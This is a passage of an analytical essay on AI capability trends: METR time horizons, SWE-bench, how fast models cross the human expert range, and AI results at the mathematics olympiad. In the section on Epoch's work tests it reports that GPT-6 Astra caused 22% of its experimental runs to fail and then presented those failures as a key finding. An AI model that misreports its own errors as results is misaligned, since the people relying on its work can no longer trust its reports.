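METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, the 2019–2025 trend implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026.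 If a working week is 40 hours, the frontier is at least one doubling, or about seven months, ahead of that projection.

### One model, two trends

Whether a model counts as a jump depends heavily on the doubling time used as the baseline. The table projects forward from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 at both the long-run rate and the faster one.

| Model | Measured horizon | Projected at 207 days per doubling | Projected at 4 months per doubling |
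|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 3.9 hours (2 months early) | 6.5 hours (2 months late) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 4.9 hours (9 months early) | 9.8 hours (1 month early) |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks like a sizeable jump against the old trend but an ordinary release against the new one. The comparison is rough because METR measured Opus 4.6 on the revised suite and the other two models on the original. It also starts from o3, which was already above the long-run trend line, so the later models look less far ahead of schedule than they would if measured against that line.

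The measurements are too imprecise to settle the matter. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range equal to about two years of progress at the long-run rate. METR doubted the upper end, which was high because the suite had too few long tasks to rule it out. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* raises the same problem with Opus 4.6 and asks whether the model might be a year ahead of the trend without anyone being able to tell. On the old trend, a year ahead would be a horizon of about 17 hours, well within the factor of two by which METR's estimates are often uncertain in either direction. Two years ahead, Greenblatt's threshold for a huge jump, would be about 57 hours.

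Time horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 without the tasks METR had made public. Most of the difference comes from a handful of research engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. At 7 hours, Opus 4.6 would be about two months behind the four-month trend.

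The logistic fit can also lower a model's estimated time horizon when the model does better on short tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. Its occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length.

The doubling time is much more robust than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the estimates of how long tasks take humans in several ways, such as by allowing for people who had tried a task and failed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.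 However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope. The time horizon is therefore good evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but rather poor evidence about whether any single model jumped.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known test of similar work. It consists of real problems from large open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib, and includes only those that are well specified and that a computer can check.

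Progress looks even faster on SWE-bench Verified. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to its scores from late 2023 through 2024, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on their own tasks. Part of that difference is probably an artefact. Annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, and their estimates for the easiest problems were too low. This makes the early, weak models look weaker than they were, which exaggerates the rate of progress.

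By 2025 the climb in scores was unremarkable. A commenter on tdo's page put the best score at about 64% in April, when the takeoff scenario *AI 2027* came out, and 75% in August. *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the end of August. Only a quarter of the problems were still unsolved, which left little room for more gains of about 11 points.

SWE-bench scores also overstate how many of a model's solutions software maintainers would accept, because the automated tests check only whether the code works. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed, because of poor code quality or because they broke the project's conventions. At that rate, maintainers would accept fewer than four in ten solutions from a model scoring 75%. Counting these rejections would lower the whole curve, but it would hide or create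 a jump only if the rejection rate changed sharply from one model to the next.

### Slower, then faster

METR also ran a randomized trial to measure directly whether AI helps people work. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. Models were by then completing about half of METR's tasks on their own. The two results are compatible because the developers knew their own projects well. In a separate experiment on METR's code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did, and that the models' performance was in line with the contractors' times.

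METR's follow-up study suggests that newer models speed developers up, but METR no longer trusts the study's design. Some developers declined to take part or withheld some tasks because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk having to work without it. This left the tasks where AI helps least, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

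Other evidence is no firmer. METR cites self-reported productivity gains of about twofold in one survey and fourfold among Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview, but warns against relying on either. In July 2026, it tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 of human labour. METR let agents spend more than $10,000 and looked for the budget at which human labour becomes better value. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared on retesting. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the best result broke even with human labour at only about $3,000, or little more than a 1% improvement.

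Models do worst on work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

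### How gradual skill becomes suddenly useful

In early 2026 some observers argued that coding agents had gone from somewhat useful to transformative in about nine months, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, although no model in between was a breakthrough. They thought the underlying skill had improved gradually until it crossed a threshold of reliability.

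A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes, and an agent must get 100 steps right to do it. The programmer spends 20 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work. If the agent fails, the programmer spends another 30 minutes cleaning up and then does the job by hand. Suppose each new generation of agents makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

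| Generation | Errors per 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing the job | Programmer's average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 13% | 98 minutes |
| 2 | 10 | 37% | 77 minutes |
| 3 | 5 | 61% | 55 minutes |
| 4 | 2.5 | 78% | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 1.25 | 88% | 31 minutes |

The second generation slows the programmer down by more than a quarter, while the third saves a few minutes and the fifth halves the time. The time saved, like everything else in the table, changes gradually, but the sensible decision changes abruptly. On these numbers, once the agent succeeds 56% of the time, the programmer's best choice switches from never using it to using it for every such job. The slowdown METR found and the later signs of a speed-up are what one would expect if real tools crossed a similar threshold during 2025.

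However, the skill itself was rising fairly steeply, and that alone caused some of the surprise. Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes, and Opus 4.5's was nearly six times as long. The horizon therefore doubled about every three and a half months, which is close to the fast trend.

Coding agents are a modest example, in Yudkowsky's favor, of a technology that was nearly complete before it had much effect. They also fit Christiano's forecast of gradually improving coding assistants, which companies had been selling since 2021. How reliable an agent must be to be worth using differs from job to job. A programmer can check a one-line fix in seconds, so an unreliable agent is already useful for it, while a change to a bank's payment system needs far higher reliability. Across a whole economy, these different thresholds would spread the effect out over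 time.

The people who made the argument about coding were mainly worried about dangerous abilities, such as persuasion, designing viruses and automating AI research. They expected these abilities to depend on the same general skill, and so to cross their thresholds close together. If the abilities cross at different times instead, developers could study some of them before the rest arrive, though the last would arrive when the others were already well developed. Extrapolating a smooth trend gives warning of a crossing only if someone knows where the threshold is. In early 2025 a forecaster could have projected METR's line to a horizon of several hours, but the line did not show at what task length programmers would start handing over their work.

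## How quickly models crossed the human expert range

If, as Yudkowsky argues, the least and most able people differ only slightly on the full scale of possible minds, AI should spend little time between them. This prediction of the sudden-gains view can be tested fairly directly by measuring how quickly models cross the *human expert range*, the span of scores on a given test between a competent practitioner and the best specialists.

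### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky made the argument in 2008, in *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal only with other humans in everyday life. He drew a much longer line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all close to the left end. The idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ at most by minor genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either of theirs.

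That essay is about distances between brain designs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a claim about speed in a 2015 TED talk. He imagined that AI would take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee and more again to reach the village idiot. "A few moments later", it would be beyond the physicist Ed Witten. Bostrom's claim also assumes that a small difference between two brains takes little engineering effort to cross.

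AI Impacts rejected that assumption in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* and gave its reasons in *The range of human intelligence*. Breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people with nearly identical brains could differ a good deal in ability no matter how hard it is to build a better brain. Runners' bodies also share a design, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. AI Impacts accepted that, for both sides of the debate, differences between people are poor evidence of how hard it is to improve an AI, so one has to look at how long machines actually took.

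### Half a century in chess

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to above that of the best human player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, when a program was rated around 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the top-rated human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating.

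Draughts programs took around 40 years to go from respectable amateur to world class. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) found that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross that range, finishing in 2017. Image recognition is the exception, as AI Impacts estimated that programs went from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet in three years. AI Impacts acknowledged that most of its slow cases were board games.

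The same history can look sudden when measured from a later starting point. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating the world champion. Later programs went from random play to superhuman play within a single training run. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* argues that neither period should count as the crossing time, which should be measured from the first system at the bottom of the human range. That is the right measure of how much warning people get, because the weak systems were visible for decades.

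### Crossing times since 2023

The table shows this measure for five tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard for anyone without graduate training in the field. Codeforces runs online programming contests and rates the contestants. The AIME is the mathematics competition described earlier. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems. The accounting tasks come from Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers. Dates are model release dates, except for the programming final and the last accounting result.

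| Test | Passed non-experts | Passed typical experts | Reached or passed the best people | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | March 2023: GPT-4, about 36% against 34% | September 2024: o1-preview, 73% against 70% | No baseline | 18, non-expert to expert |
| Competition programming | No baseline | September 2024: o1-preview, ahead of 62% of Codeforces contestants | September 2025: OpenAI system, 12 problems solved against 11 | 12, typical to best |
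| AIME | No baseline | September 2024: o1-preview, 45% against about 33% | December 2025: GPT-5.2, 100%, equal to a perfect human score | 15, typical to best |
| Virology | No baseline | By February 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, ahead of 61% of virologists | Not by April 2025: o3, ahead of 94% | More than 14, typical to best |
| Accounting tasks | No baseline | Spring 2025: o3, above 37% | By October 2026: Claude Opus 5, 100% against about 90% | At most about 18, typical to best |

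These crossings took a year or two, compared with decades in chess and Go. So far, this bears out Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that crossings would keep getting shorter.

However, each complete crossing took more than one model. On the AIME, o1-preview scored 45%, the full o1 about 74% and GPT-5 around 90%, before GPT-5.2 reached the maximum. In accounting, GPT-4o scored close to zero in 2024 and GPT-5 about 69% in August 2025.

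### Who the humans were

These dates depend on the human scores used for comparison, and GPQA shows how much those scores can vary. GPQA tested each question on specialists in the field and on skilled people from other fields. The specialists got 65% right, while the outsiders got 34% despite having full use of the web and spending over half an hour on each question on average. The Diamond set keeps mainly the questions that specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. This selection raises the same specialists' score to 81% and lowers the outsiders' to 22%, which is worse than guessing.

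The 70% in the table comes from a separate group of PhD holders whom OpenAI recruited to answer the Diamond questions. If we use 81% instead, models passed typical experts six months later than the table shows, in March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%. In either case, each specialist answered questions in only one science, so the model is being compared with a panel, and no one person's score could represent the best human.

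The programming row combines two contests. Codeforces ranks models against people who choose to compete, which leaves out most professional programmers. The figure for the best humans comes from the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest, where teams of three students share a computer for five hours. Students qualify for the AIME by doing well in an earlier exam, and have three hours to complete it without a calculator. A few get every question right each year, so the test cannot show whether a model is better than they are. Distinguishing among the strongest students takes a harder contest, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad.

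The virology baseline is the most demanding, because each virologist received questions matched to their specialism and could search the internet. Even so, they averaged only 22%. The accounting baseline is much weaker. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports on 12 junior accountants who attempted simplified versions of four tasks. Their scores ranged from 0 to about 90%, so "the best" here means the best of 12 people early in their careers. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours, whereas Claude Opus 5 finished each of its 20 attempts in under ten minutes.

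Unequal time can also make models look worse than they are. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. When OpenAI published it in April 2025, people with machine-learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long and their score was the best of three attempts. According to the essay, giving agents less time may have been reasonable then because models stopped improving after a few hours of work, but models a year later would probably have made much better use of the extra time.

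### Why the crossing time depends on the test

Models take longer to cross the human expert range on a test where people's scores are far apart. A typical AIME contestant answers about 5 of the 15 questions correctly and the best answer all 15, so a model has to gain two-thirds of the total score to get from typical to best. If the best people scored only five percentage points above the typical expert, one ordinary release could pass both, and steady progress would look sudden.

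The same gain in points can also take more or less improvement, depending on the starting score. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses to relate ability to scores, ignoring lucky guesses, going from 70% to 97% takes about 1.7 times as much additional ability as going from 34% to 70%, though it adds fewer points. Steady improvement in ability therefore raises scores fastest in the middle of the scale. When a test's designers place typical human performance there, models will seem to pass people quickly and then slow down.

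Benchmark designers choose questions that current models get wrong, so scores on a new test usually start low. Developers then work on the abilities it measures, and they tend to drop the test once their models do well on it. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report results. Models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024.

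Some of the fast rises may reflect leaked questions. AIME problems and their solutions appear online soon after each contest, and a model that has seen them in training may recall an answer without being able to work it out. Deveci and Ataman found that scores often fall when a harder test of the same kind of reasoning replaces an old one. Models may have memorised the old test, or the new one may just be harder, and we can't tell which from scores alone.

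Apart from virology, the table also leaves out tests on which models have not yet finished crossing the human expert range. Those crossings may take much longer, so the typical crossing time is probably longer than the table shows.

### Standard deviations and effective compute

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that language models gain roughly one standard deviation of human performance for each tenfold increase in effective compute, which offers a way to compare crossing times across tests. A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone three above ranks about 2,700th. A model five above would be slightly better than the best person in the profession.

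He based the estimate partly on exams. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 in AP calculus, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Results for the reasoning models were similar. From o1-preview to o1 to o3, each model was about one standard deviation better than the last on both Codeforces and the AIME, and each probably used about ten times as much effective compute in reinforcement learning.

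Greenblatt also thought that overall AI progress was equivalent to about a 15-fold increase in effective compute each year, or 1.2 tenfold steps. The time to cross a gap is then

**years = gap in standard deviations ÷ (standard deviations per tenfold step × 1.2)**

He guessed that the median employee at an AI company and its best few researchers are about three standard deviations apart. The table shows the crossing time for that gap and for the five-standard-deviation gap between the median and the very top of a large profession.

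| Standard deviations per tenfold step | Gap of three | Gap of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 | 7.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 6 | 5 months | 8 months |

The lower rows reflect Greenblatt's suggestion that the return might rise to between four and six as AI reaches human level. He considered a very fast takeoff of this kind plausible but unlikely. Part of the reasoning comes from human brain size. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, score around 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Twenty increases of 12% make a brain about ten times as large, implying a gain of six standard deviations. The gain drops to three if half of each tenfold step goes to training data instead of a larger model. This argument extrapolates from a weak correlation among people to brains far larger than any that have existed, and Greenblatt gave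 more weight to what models had actually done.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes a similar argument for steep returns. Small differences in human brain development seem to separate a great physics professor from Einstein, but it is not obvious that doubling a language model's training computation would improve it as much. Either brains gain more from such changes than today's models do, or abilities start to build on one another near the level of genius. The second possibility would make Yudkowsky's picture plausible again, but no model's results have shown this compounding yet.

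The virology results fit the lower estimate well. Models moved from the 61st percentile of experts to the 94th in 14 months, a gain of about 1.3 standard deviations, or 1.1 a year against the predicted 1.2. On Codeforces and the AIME, progress was nearly three times the predicted rate, with a gain of two standard deviations in the seven months between the releases of o1-preview and o3. If Greenblatt is right about the reinforcement learning, though, each tenfold increase still yielded about one standard deviation, and progress was faster because developers increased one input a hundredfold within seven months. They could do this because they had started from so little.

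Faster growth in inputs could shorten the crossing again, even if the return on them stayed the same. Greenblatt's median guess was that effective compute would increase tenfold six times in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. At that rate, models would close a gap of three standard deviations in six months if each tenfold increase added one standard deviation, or in one month if each added six.

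### A short crossing on an unbroken trend

All of this is compatible with continuous progress. Epoch's index has recently risen 14 points a year, so a crossing that takes 12 to 18 months corresponds to roughly 14 to 21 points. This conversion is rough because no single test moves exactly with the index, but it suggests that one release would have to gain more than twice o1's 6 points to go from the level of a typical expert to that of the best expert.

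Christiano was right that AI would not leap through the human range, but it took 12 to 18 months, which is faster than his "slowly" suggests. Bostrom's few moments are too short, at least for single tests. The record best fits Davidson's smooth but fast takeoff. Anyone who saw a model match a typical competition programmer in September 2024 had a year's warning that AI would outperform the best student teams. That is enough time to notice, but not to train a new generation of programmers for different work.

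Yudkowsky's argument was about minds in general, and a set of exams can't settle it. A model may answer questions about laboratory work better than almost every virologist and still be unable to do some parts of the job that a junior colleague finds easy.

### Expert scores without expert work

Epoch's tests of models on its own work show how large that difference can be. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded six models by the standards Epoch applies to its staff, on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and every piece of work would have needed revision or been sent back.

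Few exams test for the kinds of mistakes the models made. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but produced a graph too cluttered to read easily. Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. If the models met the easy requirements first, a score of 65% may overstate how close they are to doing the job.

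No model passed the November round either. Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. Models with similar benchmark scores can evidently differ widely in useful work. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble identifying the most important results and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

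Tests on paid freelance work show a similar pattern on a larger scale. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects, from architecture to video, that took professionals a median of about 11.5 hours. People judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's version. At the index's launch in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, according to Scale AI, although models had already passed typical experts on every test in the first table. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research, the ability that matters most to takeoff.

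Models have already taken longer to cross the human expert range on whole jobs than they did on the exams, and they are still crossing it, seemingly one task at a time. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

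## Olympiad mathematics from AlphaGeometry to the 2025 gold medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) can distinguish between the strongest students, which the AIME cannot. Its problems are also new every year, so a model can't have memorised the solutions. AI's progress on it is unusually well documented because Google DeepMind published how its earlier systems worked. The best AI score rose from silver-medal level in 2024 to gold in 2025, and the systems that earned gold worked very differently from earlier ones.

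### Scores and medals

Each country sends up to six school students. On each of two days they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, each worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Full marks require a complete proof. Epoch AI explained before the 2025 contest that graders rarely give partial credit, and that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. An AI's total therefore tends to change by about seven points at a time.

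Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, so the cut-off depends on how well the other contestants do. In 2024 it was 29 points, which 58 of 609 contestants reached. In 2025 it was 35, and Gizmodo counted 67 gold medallists among 630 contestants. In three of the ten contests before 2025, four complete solutions (28 points) were enough. The same AI score could therefore earn silver one year and gold another, so medals are a poor measure of progress.

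### AlphaGeometry

Many geometry proofs need a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. To show that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, one can mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry in January 2024. The system used a language model for this step and a symbolic engine for everything else. The engine applied fixed rules of geometry until it proved the theorem or could deduce no new facts. If it hadn't found a proof, the language model proposed one more point and the engine tried again.

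The language model learned without human proofs. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, let the engine deduce what followed from them, and collected 100 million theorems with their proofs. About 9% of the proofs used an extra point, and the researchers trained the model further on those.

They tested the system on 30 IMO geometry problems set since 2000.

| Method | Problems solved |
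|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, an older algebraic technique and the previous best | 10 |
| The new symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| The engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| The engine, with rules for adding points written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Later work suggests that the starting figure of 10 was too low, which would make the rise to 25 less of a jump. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, used Wu's method to build a purely symbolic system that came within four problems of AlphaGeometry. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that even adding points at random solved 25 of the 30. That result came almost two years after AlphaGeometry, so it doesn't show that anyone could have done the same in January 2024,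 but it suggests that a good engine and many attempts can achieve much of what the trained model did. Olympiad geometry was the kind of neglected field in which Christiano expected large jumps.

### AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry could only solve geometry problems. For the July 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind paired an improved version, AlphaGeometry 2, with a new system called AlphaProof, which handled the other subjects. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

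*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof worked. A neural network took in what remained to be proved, suggested next steps and estimated how many more the proof would need. A search program then explored the most promising steps, and Lean rejected any that were invalid. Each completed proof became training data, so the network gradually got better at suggesting steps. DeepMind had used the same general approach for chess and Go.

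The main obstacle was a shortage of problems written in Lean. The researchers used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary problems into 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but they were still useful for practice because the system could try to prove or disprove them. Translation took about 100,000 chip-days, and the main training run took another 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

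For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after receiving the problem. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variations, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trained on them until it could solve the original. The table shows how its success on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems varied with the computation it used. The last two rows include this extra training.

| Computation per problem | Share solved |
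|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | 33% |
| 12 chip-hours | 44% |
| 50 chip-days | 54% |
| 500 chip-days | 58% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first. Even then, AlphaProof solved only 20% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 76% in number theory.

At the 2024 contest, experts translated the problems into formal language by hand. For each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers. On the two easier problems of this kind, AlphaProof could quickly refute most of the candidates. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, taking two to three days on each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the four solutions and gave them all full marks, for a total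 of 28. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that this was one point below gold, and that only five contestants had solved the hardest of the four.

AlphaProof may be the clearest discontinuity in the recent record, at least on a narrow measure. On miniF2F, a set of school competition problems written in formal languages, Hubert and colleagues list earlier bests of 36.6% in 2022 and 43.4% in 2024, a gain of about 3.4 points a year. AlphaProof scored 96.3% with two chip-minutes per problem:

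**(96.3 − 43.4) ÷ 3.4 ≈ 16 years of progress**

That exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and nothing on Epoch's index comes close to it. However, the earlier trend rests on very few results, and AlphaProof took a corrected version of the test. Its figures also come from the paper published in November 2025, which describes methods similar to those used at the 2024 contest but possibly not the same system. A gradualist could explain the jump the way Christiano explained AlphaGo, as the work of a rich laboratory in a neglected field. Hubert and colleagues think most academic groups could not afford such training. Others soon caught up on the easier problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 88.9% on miniF2F in 2025, although it solved only 5% of a set of university-level problems on which AlphaProof solved between 28% and 56%, depending on how much computation it used.

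### The 2025 gold medals

In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points by solving the same five problems. They worked from the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit.

Google's model was a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that Google trained it further with reinforcement learning on proofs and multi-step problems, and gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on approaching the olympiad. The contest's coordinators graded its work by the standards they applied to students. They confirmed that the proofs were correct but did not examine the model or how Google had run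 it.

OpenAI did not enter the contest, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). It tested its model on the published problems and had three former IMO medallists grade each proof until they agreed. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researchers as saying that the model used no tools and was not built specifically for the olympiad. The model worked on problems for hours, whereas o1 had taken seconds. Neither company said how much computation its model had used.

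| Year | System | Form of the proofs | Time | Points | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal, after people translated the problems | 19 seconds to 3 days per problem | 28 | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Prose | 4.5 hours per session | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Prose | 4.5 hours per session | 35 | Three former medallists |

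### One more problem each year

The best AI score was 28 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the best score in 2026 was 42. The score rose steadily, by the value of exactly one problem each year, but three scores on a scale with so few steps can't rule out much, especially when some years' problems are harder than others.

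The line also joins results from different methods. AlphaGeometry searched for proofs in a special language for geometry, AlphaProof learned to write formal proofs in most other branches of school mathematics, and the 2025 models were general language models that wrote their proofs in prose. These methods improved at very different rates. Formal provers gained about one problem between the two contests, since a system from the company Harmonic also solved five in 2025.

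Language models improved much faster. In March 2025 none did well on the USAMO, the American national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO and is about as hard. By early July the best released models could solve two of its six problems. Later that month the two experimental models solved five of the six problems at the IMO. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competition problems, found that the best models it evaluated earned slightly under 40% of the IMO points.

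The results were therefore continuous in the sense that the best score did not leap at any contest, even though the method changed twice. This is consistent with Christiano's view. He expected competitors to find improvements often enough to keep overall progress steady, and did not claim that a single method would produce all of it. A new method usually takes the record when it is only slightly better than the old one, so the record rises smoothly.

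But that smoothness can hide how fast the new method is improving. Someone who followed only the best score would have learned little about language models' proofs until they reached gold-medal level. Google had tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems, but reported only that the results "showed great promise". A weaker predecessor existed, as Christiano would expect, but outsiders had no score they could use to plot a trend.

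The 2025 models also improved in ways that the extra seven points don't measure. They didn't need experts to translate the problems, and they finished in hours instead of days. Epoch AI gave little weight to the speedup, reasoning that once a system can solve a problem at all, engineers can usually make it faster. The models' generality is harder to dismiss, because AlphaProof was trained only to prove statements in Lean, whereas techniques that improve a general language model might also help with other kinds of reasoning.

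### Why Epoch thought the medals revealed little

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the problems happened to be poorly suited to detecting a new ability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where 5 is easy for an olympiad problem and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Difficulty | What it took for people | What the models did |
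|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | A single insight | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | A long, tedious geometry argument | Worked through it |
| 3 | 25 | Doing the obvious thing | Took the same approach |
| 4 | 15 | Checking many cases | Took the same approach |
| 5 | 15 | Doing the obvious thing | Took the same approach |
| 6 | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Did not find the right answer |

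This olympiad had one exceptionally hard problem instead of the usual two hard ones. Only one earlier olympiad since 2000 had five of its six problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that period had been rated 50.

AI had already solved problems as hard as the five it solved at the 2025 IMO. In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 for difficulty, and AlphaProof's hardest problem in 2024 was rated 40. The publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the third IMO problem when given four tries, each being the one it judged best out of 32 attempts. A model that could solve nothing harder than 25 and one that could solve everything up to 45 would both have scored 35 points, so the score does not show where in that range a model's ability lay.

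The proofs contained little that was new. The first problem concerns lines that must cover a triangular array of points. A person can see that with four or more lines, one has to run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller version of the same problem, so it is enough to study the case of three lines. Chen makes this reduction in a sentence, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra, perhaps because they lack spatial intuition.

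AlphaProof's best result a year earlier had been similarly unilluminating. The system had applied the given condition repeatedly until it had covered every case, rather than building up general facts about the function in the problem. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide resembled AlphaProof's. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI's later study of the public version for Google, reports better use of background knowledge but only limited creativity.

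### Why the medals may have mattered anyway

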